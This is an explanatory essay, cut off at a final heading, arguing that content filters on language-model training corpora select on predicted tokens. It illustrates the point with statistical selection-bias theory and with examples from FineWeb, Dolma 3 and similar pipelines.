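# Why filtering a language model's training corpus selects on the tokens it must predict

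## Next-token prediction and the filtering of training text

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It learns these probabilities from trillions of words of existing text, which its developers filter before training, discarding most of it. The filters determine which texts the model is trained on, but it is less obvious whether they also change the correct prediction at a given point in a given text.

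### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. The tokens up to a given point form the prefix. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model's core task as producing a probability distribution over the next token, given the prefix. This task can include others, such as translation. If the prefix is an English sentence followed by "translated to French is", a good prediction of what comes next is a French translation of the sentence.

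The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token before seeing it. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 6.91 for one in a thousand. It is measured in nats (base-2 logarithms would give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits). Averaging over all the tokens of a text gives the loss in nats per token.

Here is the sentence "The kettle boiled dry." cut into five tokens, with invented probabilities:

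| Prefix | Next token | Probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of the text) | The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The | kettle | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The kettle | boiled | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The kettle boiled | dry | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The kettle boiled dry | . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The losses add up to 16.81 nats, or 3.36 nats per token. Many papers instead report the exponential of this average, called the perplexity, which is about 29 here. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains perplexity as the geometric average number of real choices at each step, so the model's average loss is about the same as for a choice among 29 equally likely tokens. Almost half of the total comes from "kettle", which is hard to predict because texts can open in a great many ways and few of them involve kettles.

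Adding losses is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The five probabilities in the table multiply to 0.00000005, the probability the model assigns to the whole sentence, and the negative logarithm of that number is again 16.81. A model of next tokens is therefore also a model of whole texts. This matters because most filters act on whole texts, while the model is trained to predict individual tokens.

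In next-token prediction, the text supplies its own targets, so nobody has to write them. The target after "The kettle" is "boiled" because that is the next word on the page. Once the model has made its prediction, "boiled" joins the prefix and helps predict "dry". Researchers call this self-supervised training, and it is why developers can train on trillions of examples. A filter that evaluates a page also evaluates the targets, because the page contains nothing else.

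No model gets the loss down to zero, because people do not write predictably enough. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a particle-physics paper that uses the same loss, gives the standard decomposition. The average loss equals the entropy of the data, which is the unpredictability that even a perfect predictor would face, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. So the best prediction at each prefix is the rate at which each token follows that prefix in the training text. If "dry" follows "The kettle boiled" in 2% of cases there, then 2% is the right prediction for that text, even if the rate in English at large is 5%.

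### One web page on its way into a corpus

Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots that has been growing since 2007. One page in it might contain a beekeeping club's post about feeding a colony through the winter, surrounded by a menu, a cookie notice and a "read more" link.

The steps such a page goes through are well documented for FineWeb, a corpus that Penedo and colleagues built at the company Hugging Face. First, a program called trafilatura extracts the main text from the page's HTML code and drops most of the menu. This step alone affects the model. In a comparison of small models trained on 28 billion tokens each, those trained on trafilatura's output did better than those trained on the plain-text version that Common Crawl provides. The pipeline then applies a blocklist of web addresses, aimed at adult sites. Next, a small classifier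 scores how likely the text is to be English, and the pipeline keeps pages that score at least 0.65. A set of rules then removes pages that look wrong on simple counts, such as pages that repeat themselves too much. Across 96 snapshots, 36 trillion tokens remain after these steps.

The pipeline then removes near-duplicates. It compares pages by their overlapping five-word sequences, groups those that are at least roughly 75% similar, and keeps one page from each group at random. If another site has copied the beekeeping post, the pipeline keeps only one of the two versions. A second set of rules then removes, among other things, pages on which hardly any lines end in punctuation. The resulting dataset, FineWeb, has 15 trillion tokens.

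FineWeb-Edu is a smaller corpus made by adding a classifier as the last filtering step. The team had a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a much smaller model to reproduce the grades, and kept the pages that it scored at 3 or higher. This filter has a fair chance of keeping a club's post that explains something in plain prose, but would probably remove the club's list of committee members.

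A more recent pipeline is similar. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the corpus Dolma 3, whose web portion starts from 252.6 billion documents. After extraction, each page goes through an address filter and then rules on length, symbols and internal repetition. Another rule deletes single lines of boilerplate, so the beekeeping post would lose its "read more" link and continue to the next step. A page has to pass all the rules, so their order doesn't affect which pages remain, and the developers could save computing time by running the slow English classifier late, after faster rules had reduced the pool. The length rules removed the most, about 40% of all documents, and the address filter removed under 1%. These figures depend partly on the order of the steps, since each step can only remove what earlier ones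 have left.

Dolma 3's deduplication removes exact copies, then near-copies, then long repeated passages inside pages that are otherwise distinct. Two classifiers then give each page a topic and a quality score. The counts for both corpora follow.

| Stage | FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu (tokens) | Dolma 3, web pages (documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | – | 252.6 billion |
| After address, language and text rules | 36 trillion | 38.7 billion |
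| After deduplication | 20 trillion | 9.7 billion |
| After further rules | 15 trillion | – |
| After the classifier | 1.3 trillion | 3.15 billion |

In the last step, FineWeb-Edu used a threshold to keep or discard each page. The Olmo team instead ranked the pages within each of 24 topics, discarded the bottom 40%, and included more copies of the better pages, up to seven each. They also took more from some topics than from others, so the final count of 3.15 billion reflects both the quality ranking and the choice of topics.

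Other current pipelines use a different order. *CuraWeb* (2026) first removes exact copies, which reduces 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applies its address blocklist, which leaves 39.1 billion. This may be less harmless than reordering the text rules, because the same text can appear at both an allowed address and a blocklisted one. If deduplication keeps the blocklisted copy, the next step deletes the text altogether. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes extraction, rules, a classifier for sensitive content, deduplication and two further filters built by fine-tuning language models, one of which works line by line.

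### The main kinds of filter and how common they are

These pipelines commonly use four kinds of filter. A quality classifier is a model that scores each text for quality, often measured by its resemblance to a sample that the developers consider good. For GPT-3, that sample was Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A perplexity filter keeps text to which a separate language model assigns low perplexity. The CC-100 corpus used a simple model trained on Wikipedia for this. A toxicity filter removes text that a word list or a classifier marks as abusive, hateful or obscene. Deduplication removes text that exactly or nearly repeats other text in the corpus.

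An experiment by Penedo and colleagues suggests that deduplication also selects on content, even though it targets only copies. They deduplicated across all 96 snapshots at once, giving priority to the newer ones, which removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest. They then took one snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the remaining 10% and another on the removed text, after deduplicating that text on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. The remaining text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Pages that recur across crawls evidently differ in kind from pages that appear only once.

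It is hard to count how many models train on text that has passed through such filters. The best attempt covers only the removal of harmful text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the filtering strategies they found into eight types. Their table merges successive versions of a model, so it has fewer than 55 entries. Six entries (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Yi-Lightning, T5 and Falcon) use a toxicity classifier, word rules or an address blacklist. Seven, including early models such as BERT and RoBERTa, relied on established sources such as Wikipedia. Ten, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, are listed as "not mentioned".

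Those ten models may still have been trained on filtered text, since developers who don't report a harm filter may have filtered heavily for quality, or filtered for harm without saying so. Stranisci and Hardmeier find that recent reports describe their filtering in increasingly general terms, and Penedo and colleagues note that developers often treat the curation of training data as a trade secret. Every open-corpus pipeline described above filters heavily. It is reasonable to guess that the developers of closed models do the same, though the survey cannot confirm it.

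Toxicity classifiers and word lists attract the most public attention but tend to remove the least text. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on Common Crawl text that mentions people and broke down the results by gender and origin. Each of the three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the text for every group, and the two word lists removed between 0.4% and 4.2%. A quality filter based on resemblance to Wikipedia removed 11 to 17%, and one based on resemblance to pages linked from Reddit removed 33 to 45%. If filtering changes what a model should predict, quality filters are the first to examine.

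### The base distribution and the filtered distribution

For the question about predictions, most of this machinery reduces to a comparison of the text before and after filtering. The base distribution, p(x), is the probability of drawing the text x from the collection before filtering. The filtered distribution, q(x), is the probability of drawing x from the text that passes the filter, and the model trains on this distribution.

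The link between them is the retention function a(x), the probability that the filter keeps text x. For a hard filter, such as FineWeb-Edu's threshold, a(x) is always 0 or 1. For a soft filter it can lie anywhere between. The average of a(x) over the base distribution is the acceptance rate Z, the share of base texts that the filter keeps. Then

q(x) = a(x) p(x) / Z.

Suppose the base distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely pages and a hard filter keeps 40 of them, so Z is 0.04. Each rejected page's probability falls to zero, and each accepted page's probability rises from 1/1,000 to 1/40, a factor of 25, or 1/Z.

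Soft retention already occurs in existing datasets. When FineWeb's deduplication finds four near-identical pages and keeps one at random, a(x) is 1/4 for each of them. Dolma 3 repeats some pages up to seven times, and this can also be treated as soft retention. Dividing the number of copies by seven gives a value between 0 and 1, and because Z shrinks in the same proportion, the filtered distribution is unchanged.

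Acceptance rates vary widely and depend on what text is taken as the base. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the main web source of the earlier model OLMo 2 as the top 10% of already deduplicated pages by classifier score, so Z is 0.10 for that step. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, but under 4% of the 36 trillion tokens present before deduplication. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first model for mobile phones, reports that an educational classifier keeps 48%, 17% or 4% of the words in one crawl, depending on the threshold. Only 0.08% of that pipeline's original pages reach the classifier, mostly because language identification removes more than 99% of them. The text that reaches the classifier is the sensible base for isolating the classifier's effect, since a rate counted from the raw crawl mostly reflects how little of the web is in German.

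Even with the base fixed, the acceptance rate does not show whether the correct predictions have changed. Keeping one page in 25 at random would also give a Z of 0.04, but a(x) would be the same for every text, so q would equal p and "dry" would follow "The kettle boiled" as often as before.

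## Selection on inputs and selection on targets

Statisticians have long studied when a selected sample still gives the right predictions, mostly for learners much simpler than language models. Such a learner predicts a target Y from an input X, and the two are separate pieces of information. For example, a hospital might predict whether a patient will have a side effect from a drug (Y = 1 if so, 0 if not) using only the patient's age group (X = 1 for over 60, 0 for younger). The correct prediction for each group is that group's rate of side effects, P(Y=1 | X). But some of the hospital's records are missing, so the learner is trained only on the rest.

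### Ignorable selection

Let S = 1 for a patient whose record the hospital still has. Selection is ignorable for this prediction if, within each age group, the chance of having a record is the same for patients with and without side effects:

P(S=1 | X, Y) = P(S=1 | X).

Anyone who already knows the patient's age group then learns nothing about the side effect from the fact that the record exists. Bayes' rule shows why this is the right condition:

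P(Y | X, S=1) = P(Y | X) × P(S=1 | X, Y) / P(S=1 | X).

The learner can estimate the left-hand side from the remaining records, but the hospital wants to know P(Y | X). The two are equal under ignorable selection, because the fraction is then 1. They are also equal if X completely determines Y, because selection cannot change a probability of 0 or 1.

The idea comes from work on missing data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes values to go missing. For likelihood-based methods, he answered that the data must be "missing at random" and the parameter of the missing-data process must be distinct from the parameter the analyst wants to estimate.

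Data are "missing at random" when, given the values the analyst can see, the chance that data are missing does not depend on the missing values. The name is misleading because the gaps can still follow a strong pattern. For example, if 80% of older patients' side-effect reports are missing regardless of their content, and every patient's age is recorded, the reports are missing at random.

Specialists have used the term "missing at random" inconsistently. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, distinguish a definition that concerns only the gaps that occurred from one that covers every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. They describe a disagreement between the statisticians Heitjan and Diggle about a dataset with no gaps. Heitjan called it missing at random, but Diggle disagreed because the chance of recording a value depended on the value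 itself. Diggle's reading is more useful for predictions from selected data, since the selection rule determines what a learner will find in the long run.

Rubin's condition also doesn't carry over exactly to whole missing records. When the hospital loses a record, it loses the patient's age along with the side effect. If older patients' records are more likely to disappear, the chance of losing a record depends on age, which is itself missing, so the data are not missing at random in Rubin's sense. The rate of side effects within each age group is still the same among the remaining records. Ignorable selection, as defined above, therefore doesn't bias the prediction of Y from X, but it can bias an estimate of how many patients are old.

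### The four cases

*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) distinguishes four cases, in which the chance of keeping an example depends on neither X nor Y, on X only, on Y only, or on both. Suppose the hospital treated 1,000 patients over 60, of whom 500 had a side effect, and 1,000 younger patients, of whom 200 did. The table gives the side-effect rate among the patients kept under each kind of rule.

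| Selection depends on | Patients kept | Rate, over 60 | Rate, younger | Rate, all ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no selection) | Everyone | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Neither | A random 20% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| X only | 20% of the over-60s, everyone younger | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Y only | 20% of those with a side effect, everyone without | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| X and Y | 20% of the over-60s with a side effect, everyone else | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

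Random selection and selection on X are ignorable, so the rate within each age group does not change. The overall rate falls when the hospital loses older patients' records, but only because the mix of ages changes. Under the other two rules, the chance of keeping a patient's record depends on the side effect even within an age group. This is selection on the target, and it changes the correct prediction.

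Selection on Y only changes the predictions for both age groups in the table, but it is easier to undo than selection on both because it multiplies the odds of a side effect by the same factor at every input. Here the factor is 0.2, the ratio of the two retention rates. For the over-60s the odds go from 1:1 to 1:5, a probability of 1/6, and for younger patients they go from 1:4 to 1:20, a probability of 1/21. A single correction fixes every prediction, and Zadrozny notes that machine learning already had methods for it.

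When selection depends on both the input X and the target Y, the factor varies with the input. Zadrozny concludes that one then cannot hope to learn the relation between X and Y from the selected sample, unless further information accounts for the selection and is available for the discarded cases too. This seems too pessimistic if the selection rule is known. Someone who knows that the hospital kept exactly 20% of the over-60s with side effects can multiply their number by five and recover the original rate. But people who work with selected data usually don't know the rule.

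Economists have this problem with wages. A survey records wages only for people who work, and a woman may turn down a job that pays less than the minimum she would accept. Among women with the same schooling, those with low offers are more likely to be missing from the wage data, so the recorded wages overstate what such women could earn. If having children raises the minimum a woman would accept, children will also appear to affect pay, even if employers ignore them.

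Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, treats this as an omitted-variable problem. The regression lacks a term for the average effect of selection on people with given characteristics. In his two-stage remedy, the analyst first estimates each person's probability of entering the sample, then uses it to calculate the missing term and add it to the regression. Estimating that probability requires some information about the people outside the sample, such as whether women who do not work have children. Zadrozny points out that the procedure applies only to linear regression.

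Whether selection is ignorable also depends on which variables the learner is given. Zadrozny discusses doctors who decide which patients receive a treatment, and recommends giving the learner every variable the doctors use, even one with no direct influence on side effects. Suppose half of the over-60s have weak kidneys and an 80% rate of side effects, while the other half have a 20% rate, so the overall rate is 50%. If doctors give the drug to only 20% of those with weak kidneys and to everyone else, the rate among treated over-60s is 30%. A learner given both age and kidney function still estimates rates of 80% and 20%, so for that learner the selection is on inputs. A learner given only age estimates 30% instead of 50%, so for that learner the same decisions amount to selection on the target.

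### What knowing the selection is worth

Of the 1,000 patients over 60 in the table, 500 had a side effect. Keeping a random 20% of the patients leaves 100 with a side effect and 100 without, so the probability of a side effect stays at 0.5. Keeping 20% of those with a side effect and everyone without one leaves 100 and 500, so the probability falls to 1/6. The selective rule reduces the probability by a factor of three even though it discards 400 patients, compared with 800 under the random rule.

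Consider two predictors on the 600 patients that the selective rule keeps. One knows the original population perfectly but ignores the selection, so it gives a side effect a probability of 1/2. Its loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, on every patient. The other also knows the rule and predicts 1/6. It has a loss of 1.792 on the one patient in six who had a side effect and 0.182 on the other five, for an average of

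(1/6) × 1.792 + (5/6) × 0.182 = 0.451 nats.

Modelling the selection therefore gains 0.243 nats per patient (calculated before rounding). This gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and no predictor given only the age group can gain more on these patients.

The gain disappears outside the selected data:

| Over-60s tested | Loss when predicting 1/2 | Loss when predicting 1/6 |
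|---|---|---|
| The 600 kept | 0.693 | 0.451 |
| The 400 discarded | 0.693 | 1.792 |
| All 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.987 |

All the discarded patients had a side effect, an outcome to which the adjusted predictor assigns a low probability. On the full population, its loss is 0.294 nats per patient higher than that of the predictor that doesn't account for selection. Neither predictor is better in general, because each gives the correct probabilities for a different population.

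### Covariate shift and the limited learner

Selection on inputs doesn't change the ideal prediction, but it can change what a real learner predicts. When the hospital keeps all the records of younger patients but only 20% of those of the over-60s, the over-60s shrink from half of the records to a sixth. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) calls this covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes between training and use but the distribution of outputs for each input stays the same.

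Selection on inputs does not harm a learner with unlimited data and enough capacity to represent the correct probabilities. Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) gives a short proof for the logarithmic loss. Because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, the true probabilities minimize the expected loss at each input, and therefore for every mix of inputs.

A learner with less capacity has to compromise between inputs, and the mix then matters. Suppose the hospital's model is so simple that it gives every patient the same probability, whatever their age. Its best choice is the rate across all ages, which selection on X moves from 0.35 to 0.25. The rates within the age groups have not changed, but the losses have:

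| Patients | Loss when trained on everyone | Loss after selection on X | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 0.740 | 0.837 | 0.693 |
| Younger | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.500 |

The model now fits younger patients better and older ones worse, because younger patients dominate its training data. More generally, ordinary maximum likelihood gives heavily biased results under covariate shift when the model is too simple to express the true relation, as Kanamori and Shimodaira show in their chapter of the collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues.

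Limited data have a similar effect even on a model with enough capacity. An estimate of the 50% rate among patients over 60 has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 of these patients and about 3.5 with 200. Zadrozny observes that learners in general make noisier estimates at inputs that the selection rarely keeps. The noise shrinks as the sample grows, as long as every kind of input has some chance of selection. If the hospital had lost the records of all patients over 60, adding more younger patients would not reveal the older patients' rate.

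Zadrozny tested several learning methods on the public Adult dataset, after making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training sample. The test set kept its original mix of ages. For logistic regression, the gap in error between biased and unbiased samples shrank as the samples grew. For a support vector machine, which separates two classes by a boundary with a wide margin, the gap did not shrink. Naive Bayes, which assumes that the input features are independent within each class, made more errors as the biased sample grew, which suggests that the added data fitted it more closely to the wrong mix of ages. Decision trees did well, although Zadrozny had expected the selection to distort their choice of splits.

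Zadrozny concludes that selection on inputs does not affect any learner that models P(Y | X) directly, once the sample is large enough. This holds only if the model can express the true relation. Her logistic regression example met this condition because she generated the data from a logistic curve. The hospital's one-probability model also estimates P(Y | X) directly, but selection on age changes its estimate however many patients are in the sample.

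If the selection rates are known, reweighting can correct the mix of patients. Counting each remaining patient over 60 five times brings the simple model back to 0.35. Kanamori and Shimodaira warn that such weights tend to make estimates more variable when data are finite, since a few heavily weighted cases can dominate. These weights don't correct selection on the target. Correcting that would require weights that depend on the side effect as well as on age, and estimating them would require some knowledge of the missing patients' outcomes.

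Selection also changes the score of a fixed predictor. The ideal predictor for the hospital, which assigns a probability of 0.5 to patients over 60 and 0.2 to younger patients, has an average loss of 0.597 nats on all 2,000 patients. On the patients left after selection on X, its average loss is 0.533 nats, because younger patients are easier to predict and now make up most of the test set. Zadrozny considers this a bigger practical concern than the effect on learning, because selection on inputs leaves some learners unaffected but always affects an average test score.

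She demonstrated this with records of donations to a charity, where the average gift was 15.62. She kept 30% of the donors in the lower income bands and 90% of those in the higher ones, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. The average gift in the selected samples was consistently too high, and weighting each donor by the inverse of their selection rate brought it back to 15.62. A learner can therefore have a lower loss on kept cases than on discarded ones without modelling the selection, either because the kept inputs are an easier mix or because a limited learner fits common inputs better.

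## The argument that a corpus filter selects on the target

In the hospital example, the age group was the input and the side effect was the target, so it was clear which of them a selection rule used. A web page has no such division, because its words serve as both. The argument that a filter selects on the target has four steps:

1. In next-token training, every token after the first is a target, and the tokens before it are the input.
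2. A content filter computes its verdict on a document from the document's tokens.
3. So, for a given prefix, whether the document passes generally depends on the next token and on the tokens after it.
4. So the selection is not ignorable, and the correct next-token probabilities in the filtered corpus generally differ from those in the base distribution.

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues adopted most of the rules behind an older corpus, C4, including one that discards any page with a curly bracket on it. In their test on one crawl, this rule removed 2.8% of the tokens. Programs in the language C usually contain "int main()" followed by an opening curly bracket. Suppose the bracket comes next in 90% of cases on the unfiltered web. The rule discards every page where it does, so the correct probability of the bracket falls from 0.9 to 0 in FineWeb. The surviving pages with this phrase continue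 in some other way, perhaps because they only mention it in a sentence. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs*, an account of a later corpus made from PDF files, cites the loss of many pages of code to this rule as a reason for avoiding such rules.

Most filters are less abrupt. Suppose 100 pages open with the same sentence about feeding bees in winter, then 50 explain how to do it and 50 advertise syrup. If a classifier keeps 40 of the explanations and 10 of the advertisements, an explanation follows the opening on 80% of the kept pages, up from 50% before filtering. No single word decides whether a page is kept, and a next token such as "because" makes that more likely mainly through the kind of text that tends to follow it.

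The word "generally" in step 3 allows for exceptions. Let h be the acceptance probability of a prefix, which is the probability that a document beginning with that prefix will pass the filter. After the sentence about bees, h is 0.5. Selection is ignorable at a prefix when h would be the same after every token that could come next. This may hold at some prefixes, for example where the only choice is between "color" and "colour" and the spelling doesn't affect the verdict. It can't hold at every prefix unless the filter keeps every document with the same probability, because if no token ever changed h, then h for a finished document would equal h before the first token, which is the acceptance rate Z. So a filter that favors some documents over others must change at least some next-token predictions.

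An image classifier can avoid the problem. Suppose a team trains a model to name the animal in a photograph, after using a program that cannot see the labels to discard blurred photographs. The program may discard more photographs of foxes than of cows, but once the photograph is given, the label provides no further information about whether the program kept it. This is selection on inputs. It would become selection on the target if the program also discarded photographs that didn't seem to match their labels. The same could happen if the program checked whole photographs but the model received only the left half of each. Passing the check would then be evidence about the missing half, and so possibly about the animal. A language model is in a similar position because it predicts each token from the text before it, while the filter can use the whole page to decide what to keep.

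### Random subsampling

A random draw does not use the document's tokens, so step 2 fails and the correct predictions stay the same. Penedo and colleagues relied on this when they trained two models on different random subsets of each version of their dataset and averaged the scores, treating the differences between subsets as noise.

However, a random choice does not always give every text the same chance of being kept. Under FineWeb's deduplication, a page with near-copies is less likely to survive than a unique page. If other sites copy syrup advertisements more often than explanations, deduplication removes more of the advertisements and changes what is likely to follow the opening sentence.

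### Classifiers that read only the beginning

If a classifier reads only the first k tokens of a page, the argument still applies to predictions of those tokens. For later tokens, the selection is ignorable if the prefix contains all k tokens, because the prefix then determines whether the page passes, and knowing that it passed adds no information about the rest.

Several public classifiers truncate documents in this way. The example code for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* switches truncation on. A member of the FineWeb organization, answering a question from the user divonysus, said that the pipeline truncates longer pages to the model's context length (*Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*). NVIDIA's documentation for a tool that runs this classifier and two variants, *nemo_curator.stages.text.classifiers.fineweb_edu*, gives a default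 limit of 512 tokens. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes a different quality classifier with the same limit. The report's English web corpus averages roughly 700 tokens per document (about 4.7 trillion tokens in 6.5 billion documents), so this classifier misses much of the text in longer pages. *qrater-web-base-v1.0* (2026), another web-quality classifier, has a limit of 4,096 tokens.

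Whether the first k tokens are still in the prefix depends on how the developers cut up the training text. Penedo and colleagues trained their test models on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Here is what happens to a 3,000-token page that starts at the beginning of such a sequence, if the classifier reads 512 tokens (and both programs divide the text into tokens in the same way):

| Token to predict | Is the classifier's whole input in the prefix? | Selection |
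|---|---|---|
| 2 to 512 | No, part of it is still to come | On the target |
| 513 to 2,048 | Yes | Ignorable |
| 2,049 to 3,000 | No, it was in the previous sequence | On the target |

In the last row, the model predicts the end of the page without access to its opening. The page's presence in the corpus is evidence that the opening scored well, and a page with a good opening is likely to continue differently from one with a bad opening. The same problem arose in the earlier example, where doctors chose patients by kidney function but the learner was given only age. Developers often join documents end to end before dividing them into sequences, as the Gaperon team did, so the cut can fall anywhere on a page, even within the first 512 tokens.

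The middle row can also disappear. In *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024), one filter uses a language model to judge from a document's first 10,000 tokens whether the document would be informative for training. The listed training sequences are 4,096 tokens long, so no single sequence contains all the text the filter used from a longer document.

Some classifiers also score the end of a document. For FinePDFs, Hugging Face scored the first 2,048 tokens of each document and, if the document was long, the last 2,048 as well, then used the higher score. The project's description sets the cutoff for a long document at 10,000 characters, while the example code for the Hindi classifier, *FinePDFs-Edu classifier (hin_Deva)*, sets it at 20,000. A document whose opening scores below the threshold can enter the educational subset only if it is long and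 its ending scores above the threshold. A model predicting text in that subset should therefore assign zero probability to a document ending before the length cutoff if its opening scored below the threshold.

A filter's name does not always show how much text it reads. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) replaces the original FineWeb-Edu classifier with a faster version built on fastText, a tool that scores text from the words it contains and needs no fixed length limit. *DataComp-LM* (2024) also uses fastText, with single words and pairs of neighboring words as features, and keeps a set percentage of the highest-scoring documents. A word near the end of a page can therefore change whether the page is kept. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) scores every document with three classifiers, including the fastText classifier from DataComp-LM and NVIDIA's *NemoCurator FineWeb Mixtral Edu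 Classifier*, which has the 512-token default. When developers combine classifiers like this, text beyond one classifier's limit can still affect the result.

### Address blocklists

Step 2 is false for a blocklist of web addresses, which doesn't use the page's text, but the conclusion still holds. Suppose 100 pages open with the same sentence of a story, 80 of them on general fiction sites and 20 on adult sites. The story turns explicit on 1 of the 80 and on 15 of the 20. Before filtering, 16% of the pages with this opening turn explicit. After a blocklist removes the 20 pages from adult sites, 1 in 80 does, or about 1.3%.

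The website is a hidden common cause of how a page begins and how it continues. The blocklist filters pages by website, which the opening sentence only partly reveals. Step 2 is therefore stronger than the argument requires. The argument only requires that, among documents with the same prefix, those that pass the filter tend to continue differently from those that fail. If the developers put each page's address at the start of its text, and the address stays in the context window, then whether the blocklist removes the page depends only on the prefix, and the selection becomes ignorable.

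Quality scores can also be used to select whole websites. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* summarizes each host (roughly, a website) by the median classifier score of its pages. A crawler that chose hosts by these medians would accept or reject each page mostly based on the text of other pages. This would still change the correct predictions wherever the prefix left some doubt about which host the page came from.

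### Three objections

One objection is that the filtered corpus is the population the developers want. They remove spam and gibberish on purpose, and Penedo and colleagues suggest that such text may harm models because most uses of a language model do not involve it. If the aim is to predict text like the text that passes the filter, q is the right distribution to learn and there is no bias to correct. This is true and consistent with the argument, because the claim in step 4 is only that the correct prediction for the filtered corpus differs from the one for unfiltered text. The difference matters when someone uses the model on text the filter would have rejected.

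The filtered corpus is also only an approximation of what developers want. On about 47,000 held-out pages, Hugging Face compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier's scores with grades from the larger model it imitates. By the published counts, the classifier gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the pages that the larger model had graded 3 or more, and 24% of the pages it scored 3 or more had a lower grade. The larger model's grades are themselves a proxy for what developers want. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* treats a quality score as a prediction of usefulness for training, which is itself a proxy for benchmark performance. *Gaperon* reports that quality classifiers tend to give very high scores to benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web, so filtering may increase their share of the corpus, which few developers would choose to do.

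Another objection is that the prefix usually determines whether a page passes the filter. After several paragraphs of clear explanation, a page will almost certainly pass an educational filter, whatever the next word is. This is often true, and it makes the filter's effect smaller but does not eliminate it. Suppose 98 of the 100 pages with a certain prefix pass. A token that comes next on 10 of the 100 pages can come next on at most 10 of the 98, so its probability rises from 10% to at most 10.2%. No token's probability can rise by more than about 2% of its previous value, but a rare token that comes next only on the two rejected pages falls from 2% to zero.

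Under some rules, a page can also fail as late as its last word. The curly-bracket rule, for example, rejects a page if a curly bracket appears anywhere in it.

The third objection is that the model can't learn what the filter rejects because it is never trained on the rejected text. The model doesn't need to learn this, because the filter has already changed how often each token follows each prefix in the accepted text, and training adjusts the model's probabilities toward those frequencies. In the bee example, 40 of the 50 accepted pages continue with an explanation, so a model trained on them can learn the figure of 80% without any information about the 50 rejected pages.

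The model cannot work out the filter from the accepted text alone, because many combinations of a base distribution and a retention function produce the same q. If explanations follow the opening on 80% of the accepted pages, a filter may have removed most of the advertisements, or there may never have been many. The best prediction for the training text is 80% in both cases. Learning q therefore requires less than learning p and a(x) separately.

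### Predicting the data-collection procedure

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes a stronger claim about what language models learn. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. Such a system has to model both the world and the camera, because it predicts images rather than the world directly. For a language model, the paper argues, the "camera" is the whole procedure that turns events in the world into training text, including what people put on the internet and how developers scrape it, filter it and divide it into tokens.

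Hubinger and colleagues describe a model that infers hidden facts about the world from the text so far, then uses them to predict what the procedure will produce next. One example they give of a hidden fact is the date of collection. The website a page came from could be treated the same way when the page has no address. Including addresses in the training text would help, although they warn that an address is only another observation and could be fake or wrong. That matters to someone who wants to know who really wrote a page, but it does not affect the blocklist argument, because the blocklist uses the same recorded address.

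They do not claim to have proved that models work this way, and they list alternatives, including a loose collection of heuristics and a simple model of transitions between tokens. They also expect a model to represent distant parts of the world in less detail than an author's immediate surroundings, because simulating more of the world improves its predictions less and less. The same reasoning suggests that a model would represent a filter only as far as doing so lowers its loss.

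Readers have questioned this account in published comments on the work. One objects that it seems to assume a model will automatically acquire concepts such as a scraper that visits websites and produces a dataset. This commenter thinks nothing guarantees that, and that developers would have to design or teach a model to have such concepts. The same comment notes that the procedure is changing, since later models also train on conversations with earlier ones. Another reader thought it a very strong claim that a model reasons backward from text to hidden causes. The reply was that the claim described a way to think about a predictor, not its literal mechanism.

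The four-step argument does not depend on who is right. A program that only counts which token follows each two-token prefix in FineWeb has no concept of a website or a filter, but its counts for the opening curly bracket are correctly zero for that corpus. A language model that gives the bracket a very low probability may have learned no more about the filter than this program has. Evidence for the stronger claim would have to show that the model represents the filter or its decisions separately from token frequencies.

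## How each kind of filter decides which tokens are seen

The curly-bracket rule's retention function, a(x), is 0 if page x contains a curly bracket and 1 otherwise. Most other filters first calculate a score for the page, then use a decision rule to turn that score into a probability of keeping the page. The score determines which continuations become rarer in the filtered corpus, and the decision rule determines by how much.

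### How quality classifiers score a page

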